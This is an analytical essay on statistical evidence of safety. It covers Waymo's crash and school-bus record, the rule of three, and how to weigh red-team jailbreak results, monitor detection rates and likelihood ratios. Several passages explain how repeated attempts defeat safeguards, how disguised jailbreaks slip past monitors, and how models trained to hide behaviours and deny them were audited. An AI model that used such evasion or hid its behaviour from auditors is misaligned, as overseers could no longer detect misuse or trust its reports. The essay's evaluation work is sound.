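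On this evidence, Waymo's cars were probably worse than Austin's human drivers at stopping for school buses that autumn, perhaps by a factor of about three. Peña has said that Waymo's performance around school buses is "superior to human drivers". He may have data that would prove it, but he gave none with the statement. Waymo's overall record can't settle the question either. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found 68 percent fewer crashes per mile, but very little of that mileage involves stopped school buses.

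National figures don't help much with the comparison. In a one-day count during the 2025–26 school year, 101,334 bus drivers reported 56,024 illegal passes, about one for every two bus drivers, according to School Transportation News' *Illegal School Bus Passing Numbers Indicate Decrease, 'Still Too Many'*. Austin's citations come to about one per bus every five or six school days. Austin motorists may behave better, perhaps because of the fines, but bus drivers counting by hand will also include passes that BusPatrol or the police would have rejected. Michael Hout, a psychologist at New Mexico State University, wants such surveys to record legal stops as well, because without them nobody knows how often human drivers fail to stop when the law requires it, either.

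### The chance that a pass injures someone

To estimate the harm in Austin, an analyst still needs the chance that a failure causes injury, but not the number of buses the cars met. That number multiplied by the failure rate per bus gives the number of failures, which the cameras recorded directly, at about 1.5 a week. If the cars met ten times as many buses as the analyst assumed, their failure rate was a tenth as high, and the number of failures is the same. Treating the two numbers as independently uncertain would give a range that was far too wide.

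Waymo's own record is too short to show how often an illegal pass causes harm. Its 19 passes without a collision rule out, at 95 percent confidence, only a collision chance above about 15 percent per pass. Human drivers provide a much larger sample. NHTSA's *School Bus Safety* reports that 63 people died from 2000 to 2024 in crashes that involved a driver illegally passing a stopped school bus, or about 2.5 a year. The one-day count, as extrapolated by its organisers, gives 38.4 million illegal passes a year, so there is roughly one death per 15 million passes.

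Non-fatal injuries are harder to estimate. School Transportation News' *Action Plan Puts National Spotlight on Hidden Toll of Illegal Passing* points out that official crash databases may miss many of them. Across all US road crashes, about 2.6 million people a year go to hospital and 44,000 die, a ratio of about 59 to 1. If the same ratio holds at bus stops, one pass in about 260,000 causes an injury. The true figure could plausibly be five times higher or lower.

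Then the 19 passes in Austin had a combined chance of about 1 in 14,000 of injuring someone. If a national fleet of 2,500 Waymos passed buses at Austin's rate per car, it would do so about 700 to 1,400 times in a 180-day school year. That would cause about 0.004 injuries a year, or one every 270 years. Combining the uncertainties in the size of the Austin fleet, the number of passes and the chance of injury gives a range from one injury in about 50 years to one in about 1,500.

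These numbers rest on the assumption that a Waymo passing a bus is about as dangerous as a person doing so. It could be less dangerous, because the car's sensors still detected pedestrians and at least some of the cars had slowed to a crawl. It could also be more dangerous, because a car that waits and then sets off may do so just as children are crossing, and a child who has seen it stop may expect it to stay stopped. But each pass would have to be about 270 times as dangerous as a human driver's for the fleet to cause one expected injury a year. So the expected harm was very probably small, even though the cars may well have broken the law more often than people did.

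The estimate also applies only to a fleet of that size. A faulty software release reaches every car that installs it, so a company that plans to have ten times as many cars should expect ten times as many injuries from the same fault.

### When an attacker chooses the conditions

All of this arithmetic assumes that nobody sets up the conditions in order to cause the failure. School buses, for example, stop for children whether or not a passing car has a fault. The assumption fails for jailbreaks, because the person who wants the failure deliberately creates the conditions for it.

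Suppose an odd sequence of words gets a chatbot to help with fraud, and would turn up by chance in one conversation in a trillion. At a billion conversations a day, chance alone would cause about one failure every three years. But a fraudster who knows the sequence can use it whenever he wants. The estimate of harm should then be multiplied by the number of people who want the forbidden help and are willing to try for it, not by how often the words appear in ordinary traffic.

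Chatbots and cars can each fall on either side of this distinction. A chatbot may give dangerous medical advice to someone who asked an innocent question, and the expected harm then depends on how often people ask such questions. By contrast, hardly any road has by chance a painted wall like the one Mark Rober drove a Tesla through. That failure would matter mainly if somebody put up a wall to cause a crash, and that person could also use a concrete block.

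An attacker can also repeat an attempt that fails. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, an attacker has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 95 percent chance in 300. The table gives the number of attempts an attacker needs at other success rates.

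| Chance of success per attempt | Attempts for a 50% chance | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 29 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 29,956 |

Making failures ten times rarer therefore protects much less against a persistent attacker than against accidental exposure. The expected harm from accidental exposure falls by 90 percent. But an attacker who can make 1,000 attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once if the failure rate is 1 percent, and still has a 63 percent chance of doing so if the rate is 0.1 percent.

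The attempts may not be independent. A 1 percent average could mean that every request works one time in a hundred, or that one request in a hundred always works and the others never do. In the second case, repeating the same request 100 times gains the attacker nothing. Real systems fall in between, so the formula overstates the average success of blind repetition across many requests. It can understate the success of attackers who learn from each refusal and change their approach.

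### What limits repeated attempts

Three hundred attempts are cheap for a program, but a developer that watches for them can make them expensive. Suppose the developer bans an account after 5 percent of failed attempts, chosen at random. The chance that an attacker with a 1 percent success rate gets a harmful answer before losing the account is

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 17\%$$

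The attacker would now need about 17 accounts to have a 95 percent chance of at least one success. If the developer caught 20 percent of failed attempts, the chance per account would fall below 5 percent. Bans therefore help most when new accounts are hard to get, for example because each one requires a verified identity or a payment card. They do not help when people can download a model's weights and run it on their own computers, because the developer can't see the attempts.

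Repetition also requires some skill, mostly in judging the replies, because someone who collects 300 answers has to recognise the correct one. A hacker can often check an answer by running the code. For other kinds of harm, an unskilled person may have no safe way to tell a working answer from a wrong one that sounds confident, and a model that produces many plausible wrong answers may waste more of an attacker's time than one that refuses.

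Finally, the harm from a jailbreak is only what it adds to the baseline of other sources, such as textbooks, websites and other models:

$$\text{extra harm} = \text{attackers} \times (\text{success with the model} - \text{success without it}) \times \text{harm per success}$$

Suppose 50 people use a jailbroken chatbot to attempt a certain fraud, and 23 percent succeed, when 20 percent would have succeeded without it. The jailbreak then causes 1.5 additional frauds, although the chatbot may have helped all 50 people. If only 1 percent would have succeeded without it, the jailbreak would cause 11. A red team that records only whether the model answered can't distinguish these two situations. To distinguish them, researchers would have to give similar people the same task with and without the model and compare how many complete it.

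## What fleet statistics prove and what they hide

Once a system is in wide use, people can count the harm it does instead of predicting it. That count reflects every condition that arose on the road, including those no tester thought to stage. But for the worst outcomes the count is often zero or close to it, and a low count is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

### The rule of three

Suppose a ferry has made 600 crossings without an engine failure. If the engine fails on a share *p* of crossings, independently each time, the probability of such a record is (1 − *p*)<sup>600</sup>. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5 percent. For *n* trials without a failure:

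$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. The ferry's upper bound is 3/600, or one failure in 200 crossings. The engine may be far more reliable than that, but a failure rate just below the bound is also consistent with the record. The bound applies only if future crossings resemble past ones, so 600 calm summer crossings don't give a bound for winter.

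### How many miles without a death

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to automated cars. American drivers were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If each mile counts as a trial, a fleet would need to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

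A single death raises the required mileage to about 435 million miles, and a second raises it to about 578 million. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent, rather than just putting an upper limit on it, would require about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are much more common, so about four million injury-free miles could show that a fleet's injury rate is no higher than the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

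Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving before release. That is still true of a new system. A large commercial fleet can now cover the required 275 million miles, but the public shares the road with the cars while the evidence accumulates. Waymo drives more than four million miles a week, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), and at that pace would cover the distance in about 16 months.

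### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas and on the same types of road, and weights the human rate toward the districts where its cars drive most. The comparison excludes freeways and includes crashes regardless of fault and injuries to people inside or outside the Waymo.

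The counts in the table follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals cover only chance variation in Waymo's count, not errors in the human rate.

| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death, according to the police report | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
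| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) study that found 68 percent fewer crashes per mile, used a different method. It started from the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA, which include trivial incidents such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. The researchers read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. They answered yes or maybe for only 22 percent of the 736 crashes left after they removed duplicates and irrelevant incidents.

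That left 64 crashes by driverless Waymos in about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. The crash rate was 0.32 times the human rate, with a 95 percent interval of 0.25 to 0.40. For crashes with a known, non-fatal injury, the ratio was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32). The researchers still relied on Waymo for the mileage, but they classified the crashes themselves.

#### Outcomes too rare to judge

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in those 50 million miles. At the human rate in the same places, about 1.1 would be expected, so a fleet of average human drivers would also have had none about a third of the time.

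Waymo doesn't publish deaths as a separate outcome, saying it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. That explanation is becoming harder to accept, because human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles at the rate in the IIHS data. A Waymo total of zero or one would already be significantly lower, though two or more might not be.

Percentages for single cities can also mislead. Waymo reports 100 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in Atlanta. In the update that CleanTechnica quotes, Waymo had none, and human drivers would have had about 1.2 over the same distance. A fleet only as safe as the average human driver would also have had none about 30 percent of the time.

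More miles can settle questions that a small number of crashes leaves open. In the IIHS data, Waymos had three crashes with cyclists, which gave a rate 1.19 times that of human drivers, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69. The cars could have been much safer for cyclists than human drivers or more than three times as dangerous. Waymo's longer record contains nine crashes that injured cyclists, where human drivers would have had 65.

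### Criticisms of the comparison

The average human driver is a low standard, as Streetsblog USA complains in its headline *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026). The average includes people who are drunk, distracted or asleep. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating this standard doesn't make a car "safe", but they defend it as a measure of how people actually drive.

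Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so their crash rate can only be roughly estimated. Kalra and Paddock cite figures linking alcohol to 41 percent of fatal crashes, distraction to 10 percent and fatigue to 2.5 percent. If excluding such drivers halved the human rate of serious-injury crashes, the expected number would fall from 58 to 29, and Waymo's three would still be about 90 percent fewer. Newer human-driven cars are also a tougher comparison than the whole fleet. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, by the insurer Swiss Re in collaboration with Waymo, Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90 percent fewer than recent models.

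Another objection is that people don't report all their crashes. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that go unreported to the police. Its reduction in injury crashes is 82 percent with this adjustment and would still be 74 percent without it.

The choice of area matters more. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while IIHS uses 1.27. Without the reporting adjustment, Waymo's figure is still about 4.6. Much of the remaining gap probably arises because Waymo gives more weight to the busy streets its cars use, while IIHS averaged over an urban area that includes Oakland. IIHS found 35 percent fewer crashes of all kinds in San Francisco and 76 percent fewer injury crashes, though the injury figure is based on only five crashes. Waymo's own figure for injury crashes there is a 90 percent reduction.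 Waymo's cars do seem to crash less often than human drivers, but the exact percentage for one city is uncertain.

Critics also point out that a robotaxi with nobody in it has fewer people to injure. Of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS crashes, 31 were empty. If all 64 crashes had caused injuries as often as those with people in the Waymo, and every unknown outcome were counted as an injury for both groups, Waymo's injury-crash rate would still be about 65 percent below the human rate. Airbag deployments are another check, since airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

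Some unfavourable comparisons use the wrong unit. A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022, the United States had about 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company's record counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so it should be compared with the second figure. Comparing it with the first makes the company look about 1.8 times worse than it is.

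### Why Tesla's crash reports don't give a crash rate

No one can make this kind of comparison from Tesla's public crash reports. US rules require companies to report crashes but not the miles they drive, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, according to IIHS. Without the mileage, a reader can't tell a dangerous small fleet from a safe large one. Tesla accounts for most of the reported crashes with driver-assistance systems, but *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes this more to the size of its fleet than to a higher risk per mile.

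Even with mileage data, the crash record of a supervised Tesla would reflect both the software and the driver. If the software drove past every stopped school bus and the driver braked each time, there would be no crash to count. Judging the software alone would require Tesla to publish how often drivers took over and what would probably have happened if they hadn't. Its driverless robotaxis don't have this problem, but calculating their crash rate would still require Tesla to release their mileage by month and city.

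*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all the companies that report driverless crashes. The comparison doesn't use mileage, so it can show what kinds of crash a system tends to have but not how often they happen. A crash type's share of the total is easy to misread as its risk. Rear-end crashes account for about 48 percent of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with 17 percent for human drivers, yet Waymo has 48 percent fewer of them per mile than human drivers do. Their share is high because Waymo's rates for other kinds of crash are even further below the human rates.

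### How an average hides a concentrated hazard

Imagine a car that always kills someone when it meets one particular situation, such as a child lying in the road at night beside a reflective sign. The situation arises once per 500 million miles. After 100 million miles, the expected number of such deaths is 0.2, and the probability that none has happened is

$$e^{-100/500} = e^{-0.2} \approx 82\%$$

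A tester who put a dummy beside the sign would expose the fault on the first run, but the fleet would have a 58 percent chance of recording no deaths from this hazard in 271 million miles. By the rule of three, the fleet would need 1.5 billion miles for a 95 percent chance of meeting the situation at least once.

The fault adds 0.2 deaths per 100 million miles, and it might not show in the average even after it had killed several people. If the car caused 0.3 deaths per 100 million miles in all other situations, its total of 0.5 would be less than half the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. That average would be correct, and replacing human drivers with this car would save lives. But nobody could tell from the average that the car had a defect that an engineer might be able to fix in a week.

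A staged test can find this fault only if somebody thinks to include the child and the sign, whereas fleet data can reveal a hazard that nobody imagined, though often only after it has hurt someone. Operators can learn earlier if they count failures in particular situations as well as crashes. For example, Waymo's injury statistics could not have revealed that its cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses, because none of the known cases ended in a collision.

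### Old software and unfamiliar roads

A fleet's total mileage mixes many versions of the software. If a company releases a new version every nine weeks and its fleet drives four million miles a week, each version drives 36 million miles. Even if nobody dies in those miles, the upper bound on that version's death rate is about 8.3 per 100 million miles, nearly eight times the human rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. At that pace, the company replaces each version before it has driven enough miles to show that its death rate is as low as the human rate.

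Waymo replies that most of its miles are recent. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives Waymo's total at the end of 2025 as 170.7 million miles, so the cars drove about 37 percent of the 271.3 million in the first half of 2026. Waymo also notes that researchers commonly pool different versions, and even different manufacturers, when they study features such as automatic braking. Pooling is a reasonable way to study whether Waymo's service has reduced injuries so far, but it can't show that next month's software is safe. For that, Waymo has to show that the update hasn't made anything worse, and it can do so only by testing the new version, including on staged hazards.

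Miles in one place are also weak evidence about another. Per mile, human drivers have about four times as many serious-injury crashes in Waymo's San Francisco service area as in Phoenix. The cities in Waymo's comparison get hardly any snow, so its 271 million miles provide almost no evidence about snow. They provide none about freeways, which the comparison excludes. Safety in rain is also uncertain, because only two of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study happened on wet roads and nobody has published how many miles the cars drove on them.

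### Missing reports

Crash statistics depend on companies reporting crashes honestly and fully. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. NHTSA later settled with Cruise over its failure to report the crash fully, according to Teoh and colleagues. They also found that companies had blacked out part of nearly every crash description and all of some.

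Waymo considers it highly unlikely that its figures omit any injury crash, because the law requires it to report such crashes and its cars' sensors record collisions. A few omissions would still leave a large reduction. If Waymo had missed three serious-injury crashes, the true total would be six and the reduction would be 90 percent instead of 95 percent. It would have had to miss 55 to eliminate the reduction.

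Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. If a Waymo stops unexpectedly and another driver swerves around it and hits a tree, the crash doesn't count against Waymo. Police data treat human drivers the same way, so the comparison is fair unless robotaxis cause more such crashes than people do, and the published rates can't show whether they do.

### Who bears the risk

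Total deaths can fall while some people become less safe. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 95 people in cars and 5 wheelchair users each year. An automated fleet that killed 40 people in cars and 10 wheelchair users would halve total deaths but double the number of wheelchair users killed. A regulator who saw only the total would have no reason to look for that increase.

The safety benefits in Waymo's figures are uneven. Its cars have 95 percent fewer crashes in which their own airbags deploy, but only about 56 percent fewer in which only another vehicle's airbags deploy. The second figure comes from subtracting the first group of crashes from all those in which any airbag deploys. The difference is probably because Waymo's software can avoid driving into other vehicles but can do less about people who drive into its cars. Breaking down injuries by road user, as Waymo does for pedestrians,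 cyclists and motorcyclists, helps to reveal such differences. Smaller groups, such as children or wheelchair users, may have too few crashes for any breakdown to be reliable.

### What monitoring of language models can count

The developer of a chatbot can count conversations, refusals, complaints and banned accounts. It can also run a program that flags suspicious conversations and have people review them. These counts help it spot a known jailbreak as it spreads, or a type of request that has suddenly become popular. But they can miss serious failures more easily than crash statistics do, because a serious crash usually leaves a wreck, an injured person or a police report. Somebody who gets forbidden help from a chatbot has good reason to keep quiet, and any harm may happen months later without anyone tracing it to the conversation.

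The number of cases a developer confirms is roughly

$$\text{confirmed cases} = \text{actual cases} \times \text{detection rate}$$

Suppose a service has 100 million conversations a month, 1,000 of them contain harmful help, and the monitor flags 60 percent of those. It also flags one in 10,000 of the harmless conversations. Reviewers then have about 10,600 conversations to read. If they make no mistakes, they confirm 600 harmful cases, and the 400 that the monitor missed go uncounted.

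Now suppose a new jailbreak spreads, and it disguises requests so well that the monitor flags only 10 percent of the harmful conversations. Harmful conversations double to 2,000, but the developer confirms only 200 of them, so the published count falls by two-thirds. This is a realistic danger because a disguise that gets a request past the model may also get it past the monitor.

The rule of three therefore needs a correction. If a monitor with detection rate *s* finds no misuse in *n* conversations, the upper bound on the misuse rate is 3/(*sn*). For a million conversations and a detection rate of 60 percent, that is five cases per million. If the detection rate is unknown, there is no bound. Detection rates can vary as widely as they did among the automatic graders that Gao compared.

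A developer can estimate its monitor's detection rate by staging failures. A red team might plant 200 harmful conversations in ordinary traffic and count how many the monitor flags. If it flags 120, the estimated rate is 60 percent, but only for the kinds of misuse the red team knew how to imitate.

Comparing two sources is another way to estimate how many cases are missing. Suppose the monitor identifies 60 accounts that misused a model, outside investigators identify 40, and eight accounts are on both lists. The monitor found eight of the investigators' 40, or 20 percent. If it found the same share of all such accounts, there are about 300, and the two lists together contain only 92 of them. The real number is probably higher, because careless users are more likely to appear on both lists and the most careful ones may appear on neither. These methods don't work for models that people run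 on their own computers.

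## Weighing one failure against a clean record

A regulator may have to weigh two results that seem to disagree, such as one harmful answer from a red team and a long run of tests in which the developer found none. The common scale is the likelihood ratio. The regulator starts with the odds that the system is unsafe and multiplies them by the ratio for each result:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{result if unsafe})}{P(\text{result if acceptable})}$$

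Ratios of 10 and 1/10 are equally strong evidence in opposite directions, and a ratio of 1 is no evidence either way. The multiplication is valid only if "unsafe" means the same thing for both results, so the regulator has to define it first.

### No failures or one failure in 520 prompts

Kaur compares two harm rates. Suppose an unsafe model gives a harmful answer in a share *p* of trials, and an acceptable model in half that share, *p*/2. Kaur chose a half because safety reports most often claim a 50 percent reduction in harm. The probability of no harmful answers in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> for the unsafe model and (1 − *p*/2)<sup>*n*</sup> for the acceptable one, so the likelihood ratio is

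$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^{n} \approx e^{-np/2}$$

For exactly one harmful answer, one trial has to fail and the other *n* − 1 have to pass. The failing trial is twice as probable under the unsafe hypothesis, which contributes a factor of 2:

$$\Lambda_1 = 2 \times \left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^{n-1}$$

The single failure therefore doubles the odds that the model is unsafe, while the passes reduce them. Which effect is larger depends on how many failures an unsafe model would have produced. The table applies both formulas to 520 prompts, the number in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests.

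| Harm rate if unsafe | Harm rate if acceptable | No harmful answers | One harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 13.7 to 1 for acceptable | 6.8 to 1 for acceptable |
| 0.5% | 0.25% | 3.7 to 1 for acceptable | 1.8 to 1 for acceptable |
| 0.27% | 0.13% | 2 to 1 for acceptable | no evidence |
| 0.13% | 0.07% | 1.4 to 1 for acceptable | 1.4 to 1 for unsafe |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 1.3 to 1 for acceptable | 1.5 to 1 for unsafe |
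| 0.01% | 0.005% | 1.03 to 1 for acceptable | 1.9 to 1 for unsafe |

At a rate of 0.1 percent, one failure is stronger evidence than a clean record. The two are equally strong near 0.13 percent, and at 1 percent the clean record is stronger.

In the first row, one harmful answer counts in the model's favour because even an acceptable model would usually give more than one in 520 trials. An unsafe model, with a failure rate of 1 percent, would give 5.2 on average, and an acceptable one, with a rate of 0.5 percent, would give 2.6. The probability of getting exactly one is 2.8 percent for the unsafe model and 19.3 percent for the acceptable one, so a single failure fits the lower rate better.

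Kaur's table gives the strength of each result but not its direction. At 1 percent, it shows the clean record as 1.4 times as strong as one failure, on a logarithmic scale. Both results favour the acceptable model, but a reader could easily think they point in opposite directions.

The same reasoning works for tests of any size. One failure is stronger evidence than a clean record if an unsafe system would have produced fewer than about 0.7 failures on average. One failure favours the acceptable system if an unsafe one would have produced more than about 1.4. For example, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million driverless miles. Exactly one fatal crash involving Waymo's cars would favour a rate half that of human drivers over a rate equal to theirs by about 10 to 1. No fatal crashes would favour the lower rate by 20 to 1.

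Evidence for the lower of two possible failure rates doesn't show that the system is safe, since both rates may be intolerable. A model that gives working instructions for a weapon in 0.5 percent of trials is dangerous, even if the other possible rate was 1 percent.

For rare harms, the number of clean trials needed soon becomes impractical. Shifting the odds by a factor of 10 takes 458 trials at a harm rate of 1 percent, 4,602 at 0.1 percent and 46,049 at 0.01 percent. Kaur calculates that if a developer can run at most 100,000 trials, a clean record can't even halve the odds once the rate is below about 1 in 70,000.

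### Whether the system can produce the harm at all

A single failure is strong evidence that a system can produce a certain harm. If the system can't produce it, an apparent failure must be a false alarm. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, a reproduced failure has a likelihood ratio of 100, which raises the odds that the system can produce the harm from 1 to 4 to 25 to 1.

A clean record over 520 trials is very weak evidence about whether a model can produce the harm at all. A model that produces it once in 100,000 trials would pass all 520 trials 99.5 percent of the time, and a model that could never produce it would pass every time, so the likelihood ratio is 0.995.

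Kaur warns against comparing the ratio for one failure on this question with the ratio for a clean record on the question about rates. Someone who did so could claim that one failure carries 18 times as much evidence as a clean record. When both ratios come from the question about rates, one failure carries only 1.7 times as much at a harm rate of 0.1 percent.

The failure has to be verified before it can count this heavily. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a red-teaming program that reported many successful jailbreaks, most of which turned out to be refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. Automatic scorers that look for certain words flag roughly 90 percent of real successes and 30 percent of harmless replies, so a flag only triples the odds that a reply is a real success, for example from 1:4 to 3:4.

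False alarms accumulate over many prompts, so a system without the failure may be almost as likely to produce at least one flag in 520 results as a system with it. The likelihood ratio for such a flag can therefore be close to 1 until a person reads the reply and confirms the failure.

### A failure found by search

Judging a red team's success requires knowing what share of unsafe systems its procedure breaks and what share of acceptable systems it breaks. The harm rate per prompt is the wrong quantity because the team doesn't sample requests at random.

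Suppose the odds that a model is unsafe are 1 to 4, a probability of 20 percent. The red team uses a search that succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. A success is 9 times as likely if the model is unsafe, so it raises the odds to 2.25 to 1, or 69 percent. Now suppose the team uses a more powerful search that succeeds against 100 percent of unsafe models and 95 percent of acceptable ones. A success is now only 1.05 times as likely if the model is unsafe, so it raises the probability from 20 to just 21 percent.

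A more powerful search is more likely to find a failure, but that failure is weaker evidence against the system because the search is also more likely to succeed on an acceptable model. If a report gives only an attack success rate, readers can't tell whether a successful attack is strong or weak evidence, because they don't know how often the same attack works on acceptable models.

An unsuccessful search can be informative even when a successful one isn't. If the powerful search broke 99 percent of unsafe models instead of all of them, it would fail on 1 percent of unsafe models and 5 percent of safe ones. A failed search would then be one-fifth as likely with an unsafe model as with a safe one, so it would lower the odds that the model is unsafe from 1:4 to 1:20.

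Limiting the search can make a success more informative. For example, the powerful search might succeed within an hour against 60 percent of unsafe models but only 5 percent of acceptable ones. A success within the hour would then have a likelihood ratio of 12, and the odds that the model is unsafe would rise to 3 to 1. This is why it is important to measure search effort when reporting a jailbreak.

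#### Why an adaptive campaign counts as one trial

According to Kaur, an expert who sends a model 100 messages, each adapted to the last reply, has run one trial. If only the last message works, the expert has not measured a failure rate of 1 percent, because they might succeed nearly every time if they started again on the same model.

If all 100 messages fail, counting them as independent trials makes the model look much safer than the evidence warrants. Kaur thinks this is the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the framework in their own favour. A second trial has to start from the beginning, with a different operator or random seed and no information from the first attempt.

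A few campaigns can give a developer a lot of evidence if they discriminate well. With success rates of 90 and 10 percent, one failed campaign divides the odds by 9, and two divide them by 81. Kaur calculates that a developer using a fixed set would need about 4,400 clean prompts to get as much evidence as one failed campaign provides, if the harm rates were 0.1 and 0.05 percent.

Unpublished campaigns can reverse the conclusion. Suppose three independent teams run the same procedure, which succeeds with probability 0.9 if the model is unsafe and 0.1 if it is acceptable. The probability that exactly one team succeeds is 3 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 2.7 percent, if the model is unsafe, and 3 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 24.3 percent, if it is acceptable. The full record therefore favours the acceptable model by 9 to 1. A reader who hears only about the successful team, and assumes no other team tried,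 would conclude that the evidence favours the unsafe model by 9 to 1.

### Rates that nobody has measured

The 90 and 10 percent in these examples are illustrative, and real values are scarce. *Comparison requires valid measurement* quotes Anthropic describing red teaming as a "qualitative approach" that can precede quantitative evaluation. To measure how often a procedure catches unsafe models, Kaur recommends trying it on a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. Developers often build such models but almost never report the result. The rate for acceptable models is even harder to find because someone must first establish that a model is acceptable.

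*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured detection rates for hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty. The researchers trained 56 models to have one such behaviour each and to deny it. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. At least one guess was right in 35.5 percent of investigations with ordinary chat alone, and in 58 percent with the best additional tool. With this tool, the investigator succeeded over 80 percent of the time when the models had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but the tool gave little or no improvement on the models hardest to audit. A detection rate from planted behaviours may therefore be a poor guide to behaviours that arise by accident.

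METR (2026), an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, raised the same problem about a real model when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low. It disagreed mainly about the sensitivity of Anthropic's tests, which had missed some minor misbehaviour. A test that would give the same result whether the risk was low or high has a likelihood ratio of 1.

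### Trials that share a cause

Kaur's formulas for 520 prompts assume independent trials, but people often write test prompts as variations on a few templates. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Statisticians make a rough correction by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts provide about as much evidence as 153 independent ones. At a harm rate of 1 percent, the evidence from a clean record shrinks from 13.7:1 to about 2.2:1.

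Stronger links between trials can make a clean record almost worthless, however long it is. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, consider safety software for a nuclear power plant, which should fail at most once in 10,000 demands. They allow a 5 percent chance that each test result tends to repeat the last one, for example because the tests are too easy or the checks on the results miss failures. They calculate the lowest confidence in the software that is consistent with the assessor's beliefs. As passes accumulate, this confidence rises at first but eventually falls toward zero.

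Confidence in the software falls because a very long clean record suggests that the tests were not independent. Software that fails on average once in 20,000 demands meets the target, but it has less than a 1 percent chance of passing 100,000 independent tests. Worse software would almost always pass them all if the tests were so closely linked that one pass guaranteed the rest. The effect depends on assuming that the software has some chance of failing. Salako and Zhao report preliminary results suggesting that it is much weaker if the assessor thinks the software may contain no faults.

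A few isolated failures can even restore confidence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that single failures scattered among many passes are evidence against close correlation between the tests, so the assessor can give the passes more weight.

### The choice of hypotheses

Kaur's result that one failure and a clean record are equally strong evidence near 0.13 percent assumes that the acceptable harm rate is half the unsafe one. If it is a tenth, they are equally strong near 0.25 percent. The assumption also limits how much a single failure can prove, because a failure can at most double the odds when one rate is twice the other. If the unsafe rate is 0.1 percent and the acceptable rate is a hundredth of that, one failure in 520 trials favours the unsafe hypothesis by about 60 to 1, compared with 1.5 to 1 in the table. An evaluator should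 therefore choose the hypotheses before seeing the results.

The amount of evidence needed also depends on the starting odds. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive without a death before someone could be 95 percent confident that they are at least as safe as human drivers. Someone who is already 90 percent confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles. Someone who is only 10 percent confident of that needs 476 million. Both apply the same likelihood ratio to each mile, but the first starts from odds of 9 to 1 that the cars are that safe, and the second from odds of 1 to 9.

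The number of attempts a clean record covers also depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four steps. Testers start an AI agent at each step ten times, and it fails all 40 times. Suppose they want to claim, with 97.5 percent confidence, that the agent has at most a 1 percent chance of completing the task. The record supports this claim for up to 169 attempts at individual steps if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

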